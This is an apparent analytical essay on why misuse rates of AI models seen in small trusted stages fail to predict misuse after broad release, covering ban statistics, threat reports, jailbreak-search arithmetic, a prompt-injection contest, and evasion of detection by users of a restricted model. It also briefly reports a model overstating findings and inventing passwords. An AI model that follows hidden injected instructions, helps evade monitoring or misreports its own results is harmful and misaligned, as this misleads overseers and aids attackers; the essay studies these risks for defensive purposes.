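The number of banned accounts is the easiest figure to find. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The last figure is nearly eight times that of the previous half-year.

The eightfold rise in bans doesn't mean that misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts alongside the bans, so outsiders can't calculate a misuse rate per user. The count also covers more than misuse in the usual sense, since Anthropic bans people for breaking its terms of service or for connecting from a country it doesn't serve. It can therefore include a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a website. The early 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy as grounds for a ban, so the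 2024 figure may not be comparable with the later ones. But the two most recent pages give the same grounds, so a change in the stated rules probably doesn't explain the jump.

Growth in customers, better detection and mass account creation could all have contributed to the rise in bans. Anthropic counted only about 40,000 fraudulent accounts in the copying campaigns, too few to explain much of the rise by themselves. Resellers may have opened far more for other customers. When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, the reseller opens another, so stricter enforcement can itself increase the number of bans.

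Some of the banned users were innocent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those reversals were about 0.4% of all bans but about 11% of appeals, up from about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024. The number of mistaken bans could be well above 42,000, because some innocent people don't bother to appeal. But most owners of throwaway accounts probably don't appeal either, so the low appeal rate is weak evidence of how accurate the bans are.

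Counts for specific kinds of misuse are much smaller. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if all those bans had fallen in the second half of 2025, they would be less than 0.06% of the 1.45 million bans in that period. Anthropic may have banned more such accounts than the 832 it analysed, and the count excludes hackers it failed to notice.

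Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file to a known abuse image. This method is reliable for known images but can't find new ones, so Anthropic uses a separate classifier for those, which produced 2,018 reports. One person can cause many reports, so these figures are not counts of users.

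Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research projects. Even in this group, which Anthropic already distrusted, most projects were ordinary civilian science, though some could have served both medicine and weapons. The count includes only projects that Anthropic could connect to such an institution, and people with something to hide presumably try to conceal that connection.

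None of these figures gives the share of all conversations that a developer's filters flag. OpenAI published a similar figure for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, but that was during a limited preview. Researchers have instead studied conversations that people agreed to share. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free, anonymous access to OpenAI's models in return for the chat logs, and collected about a million conversations. At least one of two automatic filters rated just over 10% of the users' messages as toxic.

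This 10% can't be used as the misuse rate of an ordinary public service. It is a share of messages, so a few prolific users could account for much of it, and free anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted sexual or offensive material. The filters screen for content such as insults, threats and sexual material, so they would flag a crude joke between friends but miss a polite letter impersonating a bank.

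### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports describe only the misuse that a developer caught and chose to publish. OpenAI says it has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, on a service with over a billion weekly users. This small count doesn't show how many users are hostile, because a network can be one person or hundreds, and OpenAI doesn't say how many networks it caught but left unreported and can't know how many it missed.

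Developers' choices about what to publish can understate or overstate misuse. A developer may leave out embarrassing failures, or prefer dramatic cases that make its investigators look good. Cases involving foreign governments probably get more space than ordinary fraud, even if fraud is far more common. Reports of spying could also rise just because a company hired more people who know how to recognise it.

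Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The Chinese dating studio used three companies' models, and a developer that supplied only the picture editing might have had no reason to suspect fraud. Attackers can also switch models after a ban or a refusal. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more heavily protected Fable model, then moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

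Threat reports can establish that a kind of misuse exists, and confirmed cases give a minimum count. Occasionally an outside source supports part of a report. Microsoft's security researchers described the Russian spying campaign's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account. But threat reports can't show what share of users are hostile, and they are poor evidence of whether that share is rising.

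### How much do misusers gain?

Another objection is that most reported misuse achieves little, so a large number of hostile users needn't mean much harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found no significant increase in the audiences of the campaigns it had stopped. Most of the posts that OpenAI found from the two Chinese campaigns of 2026 also got little or no response. OpenAI's general view is that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities. Even GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims because, according to Anthropic, it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work.

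Criminals still benefit from committing an old type of crime faster. After breaking into a software company, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 other organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and nobody can rerun this one without AI to measure the difference, so Anthropic's estimates of how much AI helped are informed judgements.

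Influence campaigns don't always fail either. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America and probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says that OpenAI rated the operation's impact a five, the second-highest level on the scale and the first five since it began publishing these reports. How much ChatGPT contributed is unclear. The operation also employed local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and its operators tried to take credit for events they had nothing to do with. An Iranian campaign reported at the same time used ChatGPT to polish and pitch articles under invented bylines, and about a dozen real news outlets published nearly 100 of them.

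OpenAI's examples make it likely that many misusers get little from AI, at least in influence operations. The examples can't rule out large gains in operations that nobody caught, which may well be the more competent ones. They are also weak evidence about future models. Anthropic kept looser biological safeguards on its 2025 models because tests showed the models were far from able to help an expert with dangerous research, and it has tightened the safeguards for newer models that can do more.

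### Misuse without a jailbreak

Many of these people never needed a jailbreak. The dating studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to route restricted European goods to Russia through other countries, but each request for a price or a tender document looked routine. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins in work that could produce either painkillers or poisons, and the safety classifier mostly let them continue. Anthropic had built it that way because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons and can't reliably determine an expert's intentions.

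Jailbreak counts and misuse counts therefore measure different things. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to swear adds to the jailbreak count but arguably not to the misuse count. One of the companies copying Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Counting jailbreak attempts would make that company look like thousands of attackers, and might leave out the dating studio, which had 25,000 targets.

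## Why would the hostile share change as access widens?

Broad release changes who uses an AI model, because vetting no longer keeps hostile people out. It also lets many more people look for jailbreaks, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, the rest can copy it.

### A different mix of users

The overall misuse rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how much each group uses the model. If group 1 accounts for a share s₁ of all sessions and misuses the model in a fraction r₁ of them, and likewise for the other groups, then:

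misuse rate per session = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

As an invented example, suppose ordinary users misuse a model in 1 session in 100,000 and fraudsters misuse it in half of theirs. In a trusted stage without fraudsters, the misuse rate is 1 in 100,000. If fraudsters then account for 1 session in 1,000 after broad release, the rate rises to 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 51 in 100,000. Misuse becomes about 51 times as common, although the model is the same and neither group has changed its behaviour.

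The same thing happens when counting hostile users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trusted stage has 3,000 vetted users and a hostile share of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of hostile users is 0.03, so there is a 97% chance that the stage has none. If 100 million people then sign up and 1 in 10,000 is hostile, there are 10,000 hostile users.

Most of that increase comes from the size of the service. Even if the hostile share had stayed at 1 in 100,000, the open service would have had 1,000 hostile users. A developer that knows the hostile share can allow for size by multiplying, but it can't allow for a tenfold change in that share if it cannot detect the change.

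The tenfold gap is a guess, and the real one could be much smaller or larger, but there are good reasons to expect some gap. A vetted partner has given its name and has a contract to lose, while someone using a stolen payment card has no contract and hasn't given their real name. People who want to misuse a model also seek out access, and the resellers described earlier make a living selling it.

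After broad release, the hostile share could fall as the service grows if fraudsters and hobbyists sign up sooner than people who have little use for a chatbot. The number of hostile users could still keep rising.

### Why a longer trusted stage doesn't help

If a developer kept its 3,000 vetted users for a year instead of a month before opening the model to everyone, it would learn more about them and might catch one who misuses the model only rarely. But even a perfect measurement would give only the hostile share among vetted users, which in the example is a tenth of the public's.

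Software testers have a similar problem. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, conclude that a tester's measurements are almost useless for predicting how a program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. They add that a new tester who takes over supposedly reliable software often finds important bugs quite quickly.

Even decades of use can be poor evidence that a system is secure if nobody hostile has been examining it. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the computer security researcher Ross Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. They had existed for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had taken an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks soon followed, and the technology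 became largely ineffective.

Robotaxis have less of this problem because a company can choose its first riders but can't choose who else is on the road. Even a small service encounters the district's ordinary drivers and pedestrians, including any who hate robotaxis. The company can still be misled by chance. If a man like the one who eggs Waymos in Denver turned up on average once per 700,000 residents, about 37% of cities that size would have nobody like him and 26% would have two or more. Opening in ten cities would largely correct this error because each city adds more ordinary road users. Adding more vetted AI users wouldn't show a company how unvetted users would behave.

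Robotaxis lose some of this advantage when expansion itself makes people hostile, as it did in San Francisco. They also lose some when the trouble comes from passengers, because a company can handpick its passengers only at first.

### More people looking for jailbreaks

Suppose a model has a universal jailbreak that nobody has found yet, and a searcher has a probability λ of finding it in any given hour. If λ is 1/5,000, the chance of not finding it in T hours of searching is (4,999/5,000)^T, which is very close to exp(−λT).

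With these invented numbers, 5,000 hours of testing, or about 30 people working full time for a month, would miss the jailbreak 37% of the time. After release, 20,000 hours of searching by the public would miss it only 2% of the time. On a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the public would reach 20,000 hours in less than two weeks if 1 user in 100,000 spent an hour a week searching.

Testers are worse off if there are several jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one. With ten of this difficulty, 5,000 hours of testing would leave an average of 3.7 unfound, and testers would have about a 1% chance of finding all ten.

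Testing makes slower progress when flaws vary in how hard they are to find, as real ones do. Brady and his co-authors start from the same formula, in which a single bug survives t tests with probability exp(−Et), where E is the chance that one test triggers it. If a program had only one bug, its expected failure rate would fall exponentially with testing. In large systems, however, the failure rate falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Testing quickly removes the bugs that are easy to trigger, and the rest are triggered so rarely that t hours of testing has exposed few of them. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Measurements of IBM's mainframe operating systems had already shown this pattern, and the paper explains it.

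If the failure rate falls as k/t, where t is the hours spent searching, the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours should then uncover about as many new bugs as going from 500 to 5,000 did. So a developer whose testers were still finding jailbreaks late in the trusted stage should expect the public to find more.

### Paddy and Brian

The best-known version of this argument is in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

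After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson says Brian has found 100,000, which would give him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. This appears to be a slip, since 10 million hours at the stated rate would yield 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The corrected figure strengthens the argument. Brian has done 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and has still almost certainly missed Paddy's bug, because, as Anderson writes, "different testers find different bugs".

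Anderson considers three possibilities that might help the defender. First, only 1% of the bugs might affect security, but then Paddy just needs 100 helpers, or some criminals to swap information with. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) prevents a whole type of memory error. Third, the security-critical part of the system might be small enough to check thoroughly. A safety classifier is arguably an attempt at the last two, because retraining it once can block many jailbreaks and it is much smaller than the model it protects. But requests can be worded in any way, so testers can't check everything the classifier might receive.

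Anderson's argument depends on there being a great many separate flaws. If Windows had only three bugs, each easy enough for Brian to find within a year, Paddy would have nothing left to find. So the argument applies to AI models only if they also have a great many separate flaws.

Some evidence comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as emails and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded version of an old attack counted as a new success, and the total can't show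 that there were thousands of separate flaws. Participants also saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would.

### Copying an exploit

A jailbreak might take 5,000 hours to find, but other users can paste it in a minute. Once someone finds it, the amount of misuse depends mostly on how many hostile users hear about it, rather than how many could have found it themselves. If half of the 10,000 hostile users in the earlier open-service example saw the jailbreak on a forum, 5,000 people would have a working exploit. In the trusted stage, a hostile user who found one would probably have no other hostile users to share it with.

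People can also copy exploits from one model to another. Dziemian and his co-authors identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and against several families of models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which attacks on one model often worked on others, so many systems could fail together. People could therefore develop a jailbreak on a rival's public model while a new model is still in its trusted stage. The vetted users would probably never try it, but members of the public could use it on the first day they have access.

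Exploits against robotaxis can be as easy to learn as exploits against AI systems, but they are much harder to repeat, because everyone who copies the coning trick has to find a cone and a car. Breaking into the fleet's software would be the exception.

### Attackers choose after seeing the defence

A developer could in principle measure the hostile share. But the share can change in response to what the developer does, because hostile people can look at a system's defences before deciding whether to attack it.

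Engineers estimate accident risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by its consequences, a method they developed for nuclear reactors and similar systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, its probability of success and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this is a mistake because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look for information and act on it.

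In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he picks the middle one. The attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, and any other ranking would have failed in the same way.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, everyone initially believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each by splitting the budget. Under the usual method, the defender predicts B and spends the whole budget on it. Suppose, though, that the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a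 40% chance he learns that it wouldn't and switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

Past data can mislead too, if attackers differ in skill and the defender can't tell them apart. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of successful attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
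| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as A for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. If a defender relies on that row and makes A harder, the elite attackers may switch to B and succeed more often than before. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it ranked jailbreak methods by overall success rate without knowing which methods its most skilled attackers preferred.

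Barry Ezell, a risk analyst whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the usual method goes wrong. In their example, the usual method would give the right answer if the terrorist's research could change the odds only slightly, because he would still choose B.

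People who misuse AI can try a request, see within seconds whether it works, and compare models. Zhipu's switch from Anthropic's well-protected Fable model to an older Claude model suggests that a model's hostile share depends partly on how well protected other models are. Strong safeguards could reduce a model's hostile share by sending hostile users to other models. But if every rival tightened its safeguards, those users might come back, and the developer's past measurements would then be too low.

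Most hazards to a robotaxi arise without anyone looking for its weaknesses. Drivers who run into the back of Waymos at traffic lights, for example, haven't studied the software to find when it is weakest, so their past behaviour should predict their future behaviour fairly well, at least on similar roads. The activists who used traffic cones to stop the cars are an exception, because they deliberately exploited the cars' caution.

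### How well do the assumptions hold?

Under the search formula, every hour of searching has the same chance of success. But people find the easy exploits first, so those left after testing are harder to find than average, and the public may need much longer to find them than the formula implies. Some testers also run out of ideas sooner than others. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) distinguishes fast testers from creative ones, who keep finding vulnerabilities after the easy ones are gone. A large public probably includes more creative people than a small test team does.

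Researchers also disagree about how quickly flaws run out. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) tested several models against records of browser vulnerabilities. It found that Anderson's model, which was based on reliability growth, didn't fit the records, and suggested that security flaws follow different laws from ordinary bugs. But Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which found that flaws run out very slowly, if at all. The k/t rule is therefore more useful as a warning against expecting testing to remove every flaw than for forecasting the number of jailbreaks.

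Searchers also duplicate one another's work. If 20,000 people try the same prompt from Reddit, they have done far less than 20,000 hours of independent searching. Duplication helps the developer because it wastes the public's effort and makes it more likely that the developer's own testers have already found whatever the public finds.

Two studies have estimated how often different people find the same flaw in ordinary software. In a RAND study of a stockpile of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, others had discovered about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and reports that 15 to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. The RAND figure is perhaps lower because flaws in a private stockpile are harder to find. Even at the higher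 rate, most flaws that one party finds stay unknown to others for at least a year, which supports Anderson. Jailbreaks might overlap more, since people who write in ordinary language may well think of similar ideas.

An AI developer that runs the model on its own computers can also fix it for all users at once, which may be the best reason to doubt that broad release must end badly. By contrast, people often put off updating ordinary software, and Anderson noted that most attacks on networks used flaws for which a fix was already available. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If 5,000 people each use a jailbreak once a day, a fix after one day allows about 5,000 uses, while a fix after 90 days allows about 450,000.

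Broad release can speed up the fixes, because some of the people who find jailbreaks will report them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes bug bounties as a way to recruit such people. Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally. But those conditions include fixing every flaw as soon as anyone finds it, and a developer can't fix a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret. Zero-days survive for an average of 6.9 years, according to RAND findings that Herr and Ablon (2017) presented in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. A jailbreak used every day on the developer's own computers would probably be easier to notice, but detection could still take a long time if the requests looked innocent.

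Robotaxi companies can update a whole fleet too, but they can't simply remove the caution that coning exploits.

Finally, the strongest attackers may already have access as invited testers. If a developer's testers are ten times as efficient as the public, their 5,000 hours are equivalent to 50,000 public hours, and the chance of missing the example jailbreak falls from 37% to less than 0.01%. Such a gap is plausible, since a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the 2026 contest's results. Clymer and his co-authors likewise assume that testers are more competent on average than the people the safeguards need to stop. But they are considering novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and the assumption would be much less safe for a state-backed group. They also accept that safeguards can become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows.

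Anderson thinks that evaluators paid by a company are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack its product after release. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Sky could hardly have recruited them as testers beforehand, because they had no reason to attack the system until it locked them out.

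## Can a small trusted stage reveal the misuse rate?

No AI developer seems to have published misuse rates measured the same way during a trusted stage and after broad release, so outsiders can't directly test whether the first predicts the second. But OpenAI and Anthropic have described several trusted stages in enough detail to show whom they admitted, what they counted and what they could easily have missed.

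### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it released four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned during the release. Anyone, including hostile people, could download the smallest version from the start, but that model was weak. Four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute and the universities of Oregon and Texas, partnered with OpenAI and could study larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

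People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. It watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns before. It found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. Those discussing misuse didn't seem to understand the technology well. OpenAI called this "minimal evidence of misuse" and gave it as one of several reasons for releasing the largest version.

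The report divides misusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spambot, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. The last group rarely plans in public, so this method could miss it, and the report says its findings don't rule out misuse by such groups. The partners couldn't fill this gap because they studied what GPT-2 could do rather than who was using it. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent text in each ideology. At Cornell, people rated hand-selected fake news stories from the second-smallest version as credible about 66% of the time.

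GPT-2 may also have attracted little misuse because it wasn't much use to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues note that it needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages consistently. They expected someone would eventually offer a simple interface for producing text in bulk that unskilled people could misuse, but they couldn't predict when.

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering an interface to a much stronger model, GPT-3, starting with a private trial for vetted developers and companies. This time developers sent their requests to OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could see how they used the model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for influence operations and had also expected people to write malicious software with a related model called Codex. The company stopped "hundreds of actors" who wanted to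 misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

As a safeguard, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had involved long misleading articles. A small trial of longer answers showed that the caps made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger.

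GPT-3 is good evidence that a restricted stage can reveal new kinds of misuse. Vetting did not keep out everyone who wanted to misuse the model, perhaps partly because developers built products for customers OpenAI had never vetted. But "hundreds of actors" can't be converted into a misuse rate, because OpenAI didn't give the total number of users. OpenAI had ended its waiting list shortly before publishing the post, and it didn't say how many of these actors it caught before then. It said it ended the list because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, and it did not claim that misuse was rare.

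### The DALL·E 2 figures

OpenAI came closer to publishing a misuse rate for DALL·E 2, its text-to-image system. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system, and they advised it to admit only trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). About 400 people got access, including OpenAI's employees and board members and hand-picked academics and artists. Selection could be informal. A Platformer journalist got an invitation after musing publicly about the hours he would waste on the system, according to *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Early users could make 50 images a day, according to Michigan Public (2022).

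OpenAI then widened access in steps:

| When in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Misuse figures in OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April to mid-May | A few hundred trusted users | Under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images flagged, about 30% of those confirmed |
| From 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list | None |
| From 20 July | A further million people, invited over several weeks | None |
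| From September | Anyone who signed up | None |

The figures in the top row come from Jang (2022), *DALL·E 2 research preview update*. Users had made more than 3 million images by the time of that update. OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. The confirmed rate was therefore below 0.05% × 0.3 = 0.015%, or 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared.

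OpenAI gave this rate only for downloaded or shared images and didn't say how many of those there were. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* misread the rate by applying it to all 3 million images and concluding that 450 had broken the rules. If users downloaded or shared a tenth of their images, the rate implies fewer than 45 confirmed violations among 300,000 images. It leaves out the other 2.7 million, including any forbidden images that users only viewed on screen.

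The early rate can still serve as a forecast. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Taking 2 million as the daily total, the early rate gives at most 2,000,000 × 0.00015 = 300 confirmed violations a day. This projection makes several assumptions:

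- Users downloaded or shared every image. If they kept only some of them, the projected number would be lower, which is one reason to call 300 a maximum.
- The 1.5 million later users behaved like the few hundred early ones, whom OpenAI had mostly chosen because it trusted them.
- The safeguards stayed the same. In fact, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says that it had made its filters more accurate by July. Better filters might reduce violations by blocking more requests, or increase the count by catching more of the images that got through.
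- Users had the same rules and incentives. Early users couldn't use their images commercially, and OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic faces. From July people could sell their images and pay to make more.
- The automated system flagged every violation. If reviewers checked only flagged images, violations that the system missed aren't in the rate.

So 300 is a maximum only if the other assumptions hold. If the newcomers broke the rules ten times as often, the projection would rise to 3,000 confirmed violations a day. If the system also caught only half of violations, the true number could be 6,000. OpenAI's July and September announcements gave no new rate, so outsiders can't tell which of these figures is closest.

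The rate is also per image rather than per person. OpenAI deactivated accounts after confirmed violations but didn't say how many, so 45 bad images could have come from 45 people or from one.

### Restricted models in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. The members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, other large technology and security firms, and about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). They were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic didn't plan to make the preview generally available, though it later released a protected model, Fable 5, to the public.

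A group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says they belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where people collect information about unreleased AI models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped them, and they found the model partly by guessing where it was online. Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April, two weeks after it began, when the group still had access.

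Anthropic said it was looking into "a report" of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and told CBS News that it hadn't detected any breach beyond those systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The phrase "a report" suggests that Anthropic learned of the breach from journalists, although it may have known earlier.

The group used the model for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the group avoided hacking-related requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A count of the group's hacking requests would then have been zero, and Anthropic might have concluded that it had kept outsiders away when they were only being careful.

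Anthropic admitted organisations, and David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of their employees probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He thought a leak was bound to happen. If, to use an invented number, each person with access had a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, 50 people would have about a 2% chance of causing at least one leak, and 5,000 people would have about a 92% chance. Lindner also said that China must already have obtained the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had obtained it.

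Leaks have disrupted staged releases before. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to publish the weights later. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI planned an even shorter first stage for GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and said paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each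 step. Many subscribers were annoyed by the wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout" and promised wider access soon.

Some companies, including the design company Canva, had access to Astra before the launch. Canva praised the quality of the model's work, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI also reported that, in an internal test of mistakes such as deleting data or sharing confidential information, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That matters to a business that wants to give the model access to its files. But the test measured the model's mistakes rather than misuse by users, and a low error rate might make the model more useful to a thief.

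A few days with vetted organisations could have revealed misuse only if someone had been reckless or OpenAI had been unusually quick to notice. According to the security site OODA Loop, spammers used one of OpenAI's publicly available models with AkiraBot, a program that advertised dubious search-ranking services to small businesses, for four months before outside researchers reported them. If misuse of Astra had begun on 3 September and taken as long to discover, OpenAI would have learned of it in early January 2027, months after the first stage ended. Daybreak and Glasswing both seem meant mainly to help defenders, so it would be unfair to call them failed attempts to measure misuse. But a lack of reported misuse early in either programme is not evidence that misuse will be rare.

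### What trusted users can find

Trusted users are good at showing what a model can do. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez). In June 2026, testing with Mythos also uncovered flaws in secret American government systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*). These results help a developer judge how much damage misuse could do, but not how many people would attempt it.

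Ordinary use by well-meaning people also exposes the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early trial of DALL·E 3. Among more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%, contained public figures, and the system occasionally drew such people when nobody had named them. When it drew people, they were mostly young white women. OpenAI's changes in response included a filter that removed images of public figures. Early users of DALL·E 2 had also reported biased images, and OpenAI says a later fix made users 12 times as likely to say its images showed people of diverse backgrounds.

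The same trial revealed a weakness in OpenAI's classifier for sexual images that a red-team set had not shown. OpenAI measured how often the classifier gave a higher score to a sexual image than to an innocent one. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. An early version got 98.4% on the red-team set but only 63.7% on images from the trial. After OpenAI improved the training data, the result on the trial images rose to 85.1%.

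A trusted stage should also be a good place to find safeguards that interfere with innocent people, because nearly everyone in it is innocent. For about 70% of the images flagged in DALL·E 2's first stage, reviewers did not confirm a violation. After broad release, a larger share of flags might be correct because more users would be breaking the rules. But the public also includes innocent people with needs that the trusted users didn't have, such as nurses who ask about overdoses, and a classifier that rarely blocks academics and artists might block them constantly.

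Trusted stages can also expose weak access controls, as the Mythos breach did. But the weakness might have remained unknown if the group had not told a reporter what it had done.

### What they are likely to miss

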